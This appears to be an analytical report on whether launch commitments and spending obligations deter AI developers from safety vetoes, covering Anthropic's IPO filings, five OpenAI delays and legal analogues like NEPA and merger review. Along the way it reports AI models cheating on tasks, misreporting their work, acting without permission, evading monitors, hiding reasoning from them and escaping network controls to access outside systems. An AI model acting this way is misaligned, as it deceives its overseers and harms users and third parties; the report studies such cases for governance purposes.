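Shipping Recall on time had also become risky for Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the company's security failures the day it withdrew the feature, and its chief executive had recently told staff to put security ahead of new features. Outside critics had made the danger public, so much of the damage from a later breach would have been to Microsoft's reputation. It isn't publicly known whether any internal reviewer asked for the withdrawal. The case is evidence that a company can remove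 a feature days before a launch, but it is weaker evidence that an internal veto would have been enough without the public criticism.

### Apple's advertised Siri features

Apple delayed its new Siri because the features weren't reliable enough, according to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software. This was not a safety veto, so the case is useful here only for giving some idea of the consequences of delaying a product after a company has advertised it.

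In June 2024 Apple presented a version of its Siri assistant that could answer questions using a person's messages, calendar and other apps. It advertised these abilities that autumn to sell the iPhone 16, including in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. On March 7, 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than expected and arrive "in the coming year". It also withdrew the commercial.

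Customers sued within two weeks, arguing that they had paid for features that didn't exist. Shareholders sued separately in June, alleging that Apple had misled them about how soon the features would be ready. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the customers' case, without admitting wrongdoing.

For Apple, $250 million is slightly more than five hours of sales. Still, the settlement separates the cost of a promise from the cost of a delay better than the share-price studies do. If Apple had been equally late but had never advertised the features, iPhone buyers would have had little to sue about. Most of the $250 million is therefore the cost of advertising too early. The figure excludes any loss of customer trust, and it also reflects what both sides would have spent on a trial.

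Apple's share price is weaker evidence. The shares fell almost 5% on the first trading day after the announcement, but the Nasdaq Composite fell 4% that day. A difference of about one percentage point is well within the normal daily movement of a single company's shares.

The amount at risk depends on how much customers spend because of the promise before the company keeps it. Apple had been selling the iPhone 16 for more than five months when it announced the delay, and its customers had paid hundreds of dollars each. An AI developer that advertises its next model to monthly subscribers has less to refund, because they can cancel. Its position is closer to Apple's if it sells annual plans by promising a model that reviewers haven't cleared.

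### Spending commitments in the securities filings

Anthropic started the formal process of selling shares to the public on October 26, 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, as Rijo reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion.

These obligations are very large, but they don't require Anthropic to ship a particular model on a particular day. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the agreements set minimum payments that Anthropic owes regardless of demand for its products. Anthropic owes them whether or not its reviewers clear the next model, so the payments themselves aren't part of the cost of a veto.

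They can still raise the veto price indirectly. In the example with 20 customers, each departure cost the developer $15 million in profit, because it lost $40 million of revenue but saved the $25 million it would have spent serving that customer. If the whole $25 million was for computers that the developer had already promised to pay for and couldn't use for anything else, it would save nothing and lose the full $40 million. Six departures would then cost it $240 million instead of $90 million. The increase is smaller if the developer can use the spare computers for research or other customers, which is likely while computing power is scarce.

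Flexible agreements limit this effect but cost more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than comparable multi-year agreements. Some long agreements are also less binding than they look. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a deal in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about a tenth of the $37.5 billion scheduled from December 2026 to the end of the deal.

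Default is a more serious possibility. Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computers. Its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If a veto left the company unable to make a required payment, the veto could suddenly become extremely expensive.

A single delay is unlikely to do that at present. Suppose that holding back a model for a month cost Anthropic a tenth of its quarterly revenue, or $1.7 billion. That would be about 1.3% of the $131 billion that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the company had on hand. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would add roughly $59 billion before fees at the middle of the range.

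Long-term pressure is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic made its commitments expecting much higher revenue and told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models. A company may easily be able to afford one veto but not a policy of stopping at its current level of capability. Reviewers might therefore find it easier to order a month's delay than to refuse every model above some level of danger.

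Despite hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, Anthropic had no plan in August 2026 to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This shows that such commitments don't oblige a company to sell its most capable model. It isn't necessarily a safety veto, since developers also build models purely for research.

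### What Anthropic and OpenAI have told investors about delays

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that safety measures may put it at a disadvantage to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

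Such warnings can slightly reduce the legal risk of a later veto, because investors who buy shares after reading that the company may hold models back will find it harder to argue in court that it misled them about the possibility. The share price could still fall. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, and investors who expect little sacrifice after reading it could react more strongly when the company makes one.

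Mills reported that critics have warned Anthropic's commercial ambitions could increasingly clash with its safety commitments as it faces pressure from stock-market investors. Anthropic's voting rules provide some protection. A company controlled by its seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose a majority of the directors. If the board stops a launch, outside investors can sell their shares, but they can't vote the board out. But the founders and many employees also own shares, so a fall in the share price would affect the people who make and advise on release decisions.

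OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic. It ruled out a 2026 IPO (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), so it hasn't had to publish a comparable list of obligations and risks. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the following eight years. That total is a year old and combines firm contracts with looser agreements, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. As with Anthropic, the commitments were mainly for computing capacity. They give OpenAI a strong reason to keep increasing its revenue, but the total doesn't show what the company would owe if its safety committee refused a model the day before launch.

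## Launches that were delayed or cancelled anyway

OpenAI held back five releases between June 2024 and September 2026, each time at least partly over safety. If launch commitments deter companies from using safety vetoes, these cases need an explanation. The explanation depends on how firmly OpenAI had committed to each release and who made the decision.

In the table, "management" means that executives announced or explained the decision and no public source credits the board's Safety and Security Committee.

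| Release | What OpenAI had announced | What it had promised outsiders | Who decided | Safety finding | Length of delay | What users had in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o voice mode (June 2024) | A small test in late June | Access for paying subscribers within weeks | Management | The model needed to refuse some content more reliably | About a month for the first testers | An older voice mode, and GPT-4o for text and images |
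| Open-weight model (summer 2025) | Early summer, then a week in mid-July | A free download, with no known contracts | Management | None yet, but high-risk areas needed more tests | About three weeks past the July date | OpenAI's closed models and rivals' open ones |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | A preview, with wider release to follow | Early access for a few partners | Management, at the White House's request | Concern about cyberattacks | 13 days from preview to wide release | Older models, or the preview for partners |
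| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | An upcoming model, with no date | An eventual release | Management | Possible Critical cyber abilities, later confirmed | "Several weeks" | GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Nothing | Nothing known | Management | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |

### The voice mode and the open-weight model

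OpenAI demonstrated the new voice mode at the GPT-4o launch in May 2024. On June 25 it postponed the first test by a month because it wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and because it needed more infrastructure to give millions of people instant replies. The infrastructure shortage alone might have delayed the launch. A small group of subscribers got the feature on July 30, and most others got it in September.

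OpenAI twice delayed its open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. In June 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release for a reason unrelated to safety. Researchers had done something unexpected that he thought was worth waiting for. On July 11, days before the new date, he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

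Altman's reason fits the veto formula well, because q is higher for a model that OpenAI can't withdraw after launch to limit the harm.

The second delay also hurt OpenAI competitively. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its open model Kimi K2 that same week, as Particle News noted. Before releasing its own model on August 5, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this copy stayed below the High threshold.

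### GPT-5.6

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models for a few trusted partners and held back the wider release at the White House's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Officials were concerned about the models' cyber abilities. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The models came out on July 9.

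OpenAI had good reason to agree. Two weeks before the preview, the government had barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5, three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. If OpenAI expected similar treatment, it stood to lose more by releasing GPT-5.6 on schedule than by waiting. OpenAI still objected to the process, saying it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

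A different safety finding didn't stop the release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave software tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. It was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting this kind of behavior, but warned that future models might hide it better.

### GPT-6 Astra

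Astra had no public launch date when OpenAI warned on August 7 that it couldn't rule out the model having Critical cyber abilities. The timing of the release was still unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI must have had some internal schedule, because a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

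Without an original launch date, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the delay. The 27 days between the warning and the launch don't measure it, because part of the delay may have come before the warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who said that OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in and then taken extra time for safety.

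Slowing down was expensive for OpenAI, which wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also said that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. At launch, only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, although Forlini reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This is the best evidence in the five cases that management accepted a commercial loss. The Preparedness Framework probably helped, because it required stronger safeguards for a Critical model regardless of what the delay cost.

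Some of the delay also served a business purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that a limited first release gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity for what a spokesperson called "a very large model".

By launch, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several safety tests. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks, since OpenAI also credited long-running alignment projects.

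OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, pointing out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

OpenAI had already said in August that it would eventually release Astra, as Axios reported while the safety work was still going on. Under this mild commitment, reviewers could still ask for more weeks, but a permanent refusal would have contradicted the company's public statement.

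### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI abandoned the version of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it.

Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. 鲍's *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese account of the *Journal*'s story, reported that it also went ahead with tasks without users' permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

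OpenAI apparently never announced a launch date for GPT-6.1. None of the reports on the cancellation mentions an earlier announcement, and outsiders seem to have learned about the October plan only when the *Journal* reported that it had been cancelled. OpenAI may have told some customers privately, but no broken contract has become public.

The timing still looked awkward, because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, but the company had other products to show. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed a week before the cancellation. On the day of the conference, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's safety report with a section on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

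OpenAI also lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it would have by cancelling a whole model. It planned to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models on it, so it could still use much of the earlier work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October launch.

### How hard a test these cases are

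In all five cases OpenAI had a fallback release, meaning an older model, a smaller model or a limited release that a company can supply while it holds the new one back. None of the delays is known to have triggered a contract penalty. The firmest dates were late June for a small voice test and a week in July for a model that OpenAI planned to give away. K was probably low except in the case of Astra, where the safety work was plainly expensive.

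These cases show that a company can move a launch date after announcing it. They provide much less evidence about whether reviewers would stop a launch when doing so is expensive.

Suppose one theory holds that reviewers ignore how much a veto would disrupt launch dates and customer commitments, and another holds that they respond to it. When a model is worrying and a veto would cause little disruption, reviewers stop the launch 90% of the time under the first theory and 85% under the second. Each such stop multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so five of them multiply the odds by only 1.33.

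Suppose the company has signed delivery contracts and has no older model to offer. Reviewers would still stop the launch 90% of the time under the first theory, but only 30% of the time under the second, so a single stop would triple the odds in favor of the first theory. None of OpenAI's five cases comes close to meeting those conditions. Microsoft's case is a little closer, because it withdrew Recall five days before its partners' computers went on sale, but the computers worked without Recall.

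### Whether the safety committee decided

No public source shows that the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of these delays. The committee wasn't independent of management when OpenAI delayed voice mode, because Altman was a member until OpenAI reorganized it that September.

By 2026 the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The committee presumably allowed Astra's launch, but that doesn't mean it had asked for the delay. The company made the statements about Astra, and Jain spoke for OpenAI about GPT-6.1.

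Zico Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested two delays. He was probably referring to other launches, because the case went to trial in the spring of 2026, before the three delays of that summer and fall. The open-weight model could be one of the two, but nothing public connects its delay to the committee.

When managers want to wait, no one needs to veto the launch. The committee's power matters most when it wants to stop a release that management wants, and no such dispute is visible in the five cases.

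A committee that seldom uses its veto isn't necessarily weak, because managers who expect it to refuse a model may withdraw the model first. Jain's team might have given up on GPT-6.1 partly for this reason. To find out, an investigator would need to know what management expected the committee to do.

OpenAI's board once openly confronted management and lost. On November 17, 2023, the directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Nearly all the employees had threatened to quit, and the dispute had endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

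The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, but the consequences made their decision impossible to sustain. The episode is more direct evidence that a veto can be too damaging to use than the five delays are against it. But it is an imperfect guide to release decisions, because delaying a model for a month would threaten employees far less than losing their chief executive and perhaps their share sale. The committee's legal position has also improved since then.

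### OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026

On August 14, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its training pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

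OpenAI and Anthropic both faced strong competition and were preparing for expected share offerings, so these pressures cannot fully explain why only OpenAI paused. But their recent accidents differed. OpenAI's models escaped on their own in the Hugging Face break-in, while Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems only after someone accidentally gave them internet access during a test. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behavior that might require a pause.

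Anthropic had no reason to stop if it was right about its safeguards, but if it was wrong, it may have continued partly because stopping was too expensive. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it was right, so the contrast between the two companies can't show which was more willing to accept a delay. They also differed less than it seemed, because Anthropic had also once delayed a training run over security, and both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first.

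Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, which no fixed delay can guarantee.

### Other reasons to stop in 2026

Three of the five delays fell within 14 weeks, between June 26 and September 28, 2026. Several things made stopping unusually attractive during that period:

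- **Security incidents.** After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian government and the United Nations found that OpenAI agents had also gained unauthorized access to their websites. A week before the GPT-6.1 cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got past network controls and reached an outside chatbot. GPT-6.1 was a separate model, according to 鲍, but another accident would have looked much worse after these.
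- **Government pressure.** By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). On the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported.
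- **Staff departures.** Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and several other senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.
- **Share offerings.** A company that is about to sell shares wants to show growth, but it also wants to avoid a scandal. OpenAI was reportedly already considering putting its offering off until 2027, which would have made a few weeks of lost sales less urgent.

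The first of these probably mattered most. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite METR's finding on cheating, and in September it cancelled GPT-6.1 over a related kind of dishonesty. The two findings aren't directly comparable, and GPT-6.1 was also judged against a better-behaved predecessor. But Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, which gave OpenAI a concrete reason to take such findings more seriously.

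Government pressure is a better explanation for GPT-5.6 than for the other two. The US government's review of Astra was voluntary and led to no requests for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Florida's request probably came too late to affect GPT-6.1, since OpenAI must have decided before the *Journal* published its story that day.

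Competition may have affected when the Astra delay ended. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the week Astra launched. No report says OpenAI hurried in response.

These explanations are compatible with the veto formula. Accidents give reviewers reason to raise their estimate of q, and under political scrutiny the developer would bear more of any harm itself. If researchers would quit over a release, K is lower because a veto would keep them. But these explanations also make it hard to generalize from 2026. In a year without accidents or political scrutiny, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 with a warning about its honesty.

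### Decisions that outsiders never see

A list of stopped launches leaves out the launches that reviewers wanted to stop but approved. Suppose reviewers have serious doubts about 20 models, stop five, and approve the other 15 because refusing would cost too much. Outsiders see five stops and 15 ordinary launches. They would see the same thing if the reviewers had serious doubts about only five of the 20 and stopped all five, even though the veto would then have worked every time instead of a quarter of the time.

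Successful vetoes can also go unseen. Without the *Journal*'s story, the public might never have heard of GPT-6.1. The two delays Kolter mentioned in his testimony remain unidentified, and his committee may have stopped or slowed other models before outsiders knew they existed. The public record could therefore make the committee look stronger or weaker than it is.

People who know about such decisions have reasons to keep quiet. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the fall of 2026 wrote to the committee that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they had followed the working norms of the time. This is their side of an employment dispute, and they complain about dismissals and openness rather than a particular launch. But if they are right about the fear,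 staff who see a doubtful approval are now less likely to report it.

Paul Christiano, the committee's newest member, wants outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way. They would need to know, for each launch, when reviewers first objected, how much time the reviewers asked for and how much they got.

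## Rules that forbid commitments before review is finished

A company could keep its safety veto practical to use by banning launch commitments until reviewers have cleared the model. No leading AI developer appears to have published such a ban. But American law has restricted early commitments in other fields for decades, and the cases show how people get around the restrictions.

### The Makah whaling agreement

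The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option, so an agency that has already promised to act can do the study and carry on as planned.

*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a decision by the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, concerned such a commitment. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, had a treaty right to hunt whales but had stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the whale came off the endangered species list in 1994, the tribe asked the government to help it get a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt.

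NOAA had not yet begun an environmental assessment. It promised one in July 1997, after opponents complained, and circulated a draft 28 days later. On October 13 it signed a new agreement with the tribe. Four days later, the day before the Commission's meeting, it published a final assessment that found no significant impact.

The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late, because NOAA had already made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" in March 1996. After that date, a finding of significant harm could have forced NOAA to break a contract. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the environmental finding, but it hadn't.

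Part of the harm from a veto was described in the assessment itself, according to which any appearance of withdrawing support would probably "plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States". The majority took this as a strong sign that the agencies were predisposed to find no significant impact.

The court set aside the finding, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. If anyone challenged the new assessment, the agencies would have to prove that they had done it objectively. But the court let agencies prefer an outcome before a review. It contrasted the whaling agreement with a tentative logging schedule that the Forest Service remained free to change. An AI company's internal launch schedule is like the logging schedule if managers are truly free to change it.

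Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, pointing out that the majority hadn't identified any error in the assessment. NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt, so he thought the contract hadn't committed the agency to allowing a hunt. He warned that the ruling would push officials' preferences into "the land of winks and nods" and encourage them to pick assessors who would reach the answer they wanted.

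Kleinfeld's first objection is weaker for AI, because outsiders can check a published environmental assessment much more easily than a safety decision based on confidential tests. His warning about winks and nods applies to AI companies too, but a private preference is easier to abandon than a signed contract. Even a rule that only replaces contracts with private commitments can therefore make a veto easier to use.

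The remedy had limited effect. The tribe had already killed a whale in May 1999, a year before the ruling. After the ruling, the agencies did a second assessment and approved the hunt again, which led to another lawsuit, the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. Evans*. The government lost again, and The Seattle Times' *Makah whale hunts illegal* (2003) reported that the government had twice failed to analyze the hunt's effects adequately. Cancelling a commitment lets reviewers choose again without changing what the people in charge want.

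### Save Tara

A clause making a deal subject to later review does not always protect an agency that signs early from a result like *Metcalf*. The city of West Hollywood had such a clause and still lost at the California Supreme Court in *Save Tara v. City of W. Hollywood* (2008).

The city owned a 1923 house nicknamed Tara. Two nonprofit developers wanted to build about 35 homes for low-income elderly people on the site. California law requires a public agency to prepare an environmental report before it approves a project that may have significant effects. In May 2004, without a report, the city council approved an agreement to transfer the property and lend the developers $1 million. The transfer and roughly half of the loan were conditional on completing the environmental review.

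The court looked at what else the city had done:

- It had promised about $475,000 of the loan unconditionally. The developers would repay this from the project's income, so the city would lose the money if it refused the project.
- The agreement let the city manager waive the review condition. The city removed that power only after opponents sued.
- After the project won a $4.2 million federal grant, the mayor announced that the money would be used to build it. The housing manager told a resident that the city must "continue on a path that fulfills this obligation".
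- Staff had already rejected other uses for the site, such as a park or a library.
- Tenants would have to move out before the city gave its final approval.

The judges asked whether the city had committed itself "as a practical matter", so that it could no longer seriously consider alternatives, including dropping the project. They called the review clause "relevant but not determinative". They unanimously ordered the city to cancel its approvals and reconsider them in light of an environmental report.

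Both sides had offered simpler tests. The city wanted only unconditional agreements to count. The court rejected this because a conditional agreement can also build political and financial momentum. The opponents wanted any agreement about a well-defined project to count, which would have stopped cities from giving developers the early help they often need to study a project or raise money for it. Under the court's test, agencies may sign preliminary agreements and show enthusiasm. They may also agree to buy land before a review, provided they make its future use conditional on the review. In a competitive property market, the land might otherwise be sold to someone else before the review is finished.

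*Save Tara* fits the argument that commitments make vetoes harder to use better than *Metcalf* does, because the court considered everything that made refusal difficult. An AI company that puts a safety clause in every contract, but also announces a date and starts moving customers off its old model, would be in much the same position as West Hollywood. The drawback is that nobody can be sure in advance which commitments go too far. A sales manager needs a clear rule more than a court does, and even the judges admitted that a bright-line rule would be desirable.

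### What federal law still requires

Since 2025, federal support for the *Metcalf* rule has weakened. The judges had relied partly on government-wide regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. One of these, reproduced in Casemine's *Limitations on actions during NEPA process* (2016), barred actions that would "limit the choice of reasonable alternatives" before an agency recorded its decision. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

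The statute remains in force, so agencies must still prepare an impact statement for a major action with reasonably foreseeable significant effects. If the effects are unknown or don't seem significant, the agency must do a shorter assessment, unless the action is in an exempt category. An impact statement has to cover irreversible commitments of federal resources and accompany the proposal through the agency's review. But the statute doesn't explicitly ban signing a contract before the review is finished.

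Each agency now sets its own procedures. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) leaves the limits on decisions during a review to a handbook, partly because the department can change a handbook faster than a regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own binding version of the old rule in January 2025, according to the legal reference site FindLaw.

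Courts also have less room to intervene. Scarlett (2025) told agencies in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* that the Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* requires "substantial deference" to reasonable agency conclusions. The Court added that a flawed review need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently, which is close to Kleinfeld's position. *Seven County* didn't overrule *Metcalf* because it wasn't about contracts signed before a review, but a court might now be slower to order a new assessment.

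An AI company's safety policy has the same weakness as the Interior Department's handbook if management can rewrite it on its own. A ban on early commitments would be more durable in a document that management can't change without someone else's consent.

### What drug companies may say before approval

Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs*, a company may not claim "in a promotional context" that an investigational drug (one it is still testing) is safe or effective, or otherwise promote it. The company also may not sell the drug commercially or test-market it, but it may share scientific findings, including in the popular press.

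Whether a statement counts as science or promotion depends partly on where the company makes it. On August 21, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Alar Pharmaceuticals a letter about a long-acting ketamine injection for depression. FDA Law Blog's *OPDP’s Latest Reminder on Preapproval Promotion* (2026) reported that Alar had made promotional claims at its booth during a psychiatrists' conference. The FDA objected that the display and a brochure presented the drug as safe and effective, according to the law firm AGG (2026). Alar could have presented its trial results in a scientific talk at the same conference. The letter was one of the FDA's milder types and carried no fine.

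Insurers get more information because they plan their budgets and coverage months or years ahead, as ArentFox Schiff's *Pay(or) Attention, Drug and Device Makers* explains. In December 2022, Congress passed a law allowing companies to give insurers certain facts before approval. The FDA proposed new guidance on that law in 2026 and took comments until August 3, according to Cooley's *What Can You Tell Payors Preapproval?* (2026). Under the draft, companies could share information including the expected approval date, prices, forecasts of patient use and factual study results, according to National Law Review. They could not draw conclusions about safety or effectiveness. The exception covers buyers with expertise in health economics, not patients or doctors choosing a treatment.

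Drug companies can still make some launch commitments before approval. They tell investors when they expect a decision, and many hire sales staff and manufacture stock before they get it. The ban on promoting a drug before approval mainly protects patients and doctors from unproven claims. It also means fewer people are counting on the drug when the FDA decides, so a refusal would cause less disappointment.

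An AI company's safety committee needs limits on early commitments more than the FDA does, because its own company loses revenue when the committee blocks a launch, while the FDA loses none when it refuses a drug.

### Mergers

Merger law lets companies commit to a deal but not carry it out until the review is finished. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. During the wait, the companies may sign the deal, announce it and plan how they will combine, but the buyer may not start running the other business. Lawyers call a breach of this rule gun-jumping, and in 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per day.

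In January 2025 three oil companies, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, agreed to pay a record $5.7 million penalty for gun-jumping, which means combining businesses before antitrust review is finished. XCL and Verdun had signed a deal to buy EP for about $1.4 billion in 2021. According to the Federal Trade Commission, they immediately took control of parts of EP's business and halted its new drilling, which left EP short of oil it owed its customers. The violation lasted 94 days.

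The fine was about 0.4% of the purchase price, which a company in a hurry might treat as one more cost of the deal. In 2021, Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-testing company Grail without waiting for clearance from the European Commission. The Commission accused Illumina of a similar calculation, weighing a possible fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. It fined Illumina €432 million in 2023, but withdrew the fine after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction over the deal.

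Conditional deals can also be expensive to abandon. Adobe agreed to buy the design company Figma for $20 billion but dropped the deal in December 2023 because it saw no clear path to approval in Europe and Britain. Adobe owed Figma a $1 billion termination fee even though the companies had never combined. The fee cost the regulators nothing, but if an AI company agreed to pay a customer whenever its safety committee refused a model, its own reviewers would be deciding whether the company had to pay.

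### A full ban compared with a merger-style rule

Under a merger-style rule, the hypothetical developer from the veto-price example, whose model might cause $2 billion of harm, could announce the model and sign contracts before review is finished, but the contracts would have to excuse it from delivering if reviewers refused clearance. A full ban would forbid it from doing either before clearance.

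| Cost of a veto | No rule | Merger-style rule | Full ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales lost during the fix | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Contract penalties | $80 million | none | none |
| Business lost to a rival | $90 million | $90 million | none |
| Second event and advertising | $10 million | $10 million | none |
| Veto price | $200 million | $120 million | $20 million |
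| Reviewer's threshold | 10% | 6% | 1% |

A reviewer who sees a 5% chance of the harm would still approve the model under the merger-style rule but refuse it under the full ban. A safety clause cancels the penalties, but customers are just as annoyed when the model doesn't arrive. The $90 million might shrink somewhat, because customers who know about the clause can make other plans.

Under a full ban on commitments before review is finished, some customers will choose a rival because the developer can't give them a date, and marketing will start later. The developer bears these losses even when reviewers approve the model, so they don't add to the cost of a veto.

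Suppose the ban costs $10 million per launch. Refusing the model with a 5% chance of harm prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs $20 million in delayed sales, a net gain of $80 million. The ban pays for itself only if it changes the decision on more than one model in eight, which is a lot if most models are plainly safe. A developer can raise the share of decisions the ban changes by exempting models that early tests place far below any danger threshold, so that the ban covers the doubtful ones.

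### A rule for an AI company's charter

A charter that gives a committee a safety veto could include the following rule. The sums and time limits are only examples.

1. Until the committee clears a model, nobody acting for the company may promise to release it, announce a release date or period, or announce or hold a launch event for it. Nobody may sign a contract that requires the company to deliver it, or spend more than $1 million in total on advertising it.
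2. The company may not retire an older model to make way for a new one until the committee clears the new one.
3. Staff may keep internal schedules, publish research, warn the public about dangers and make any disclosure that the law requires. They may give business customers a provisional schedule in confidence, with a written warning that the company may never release the model.
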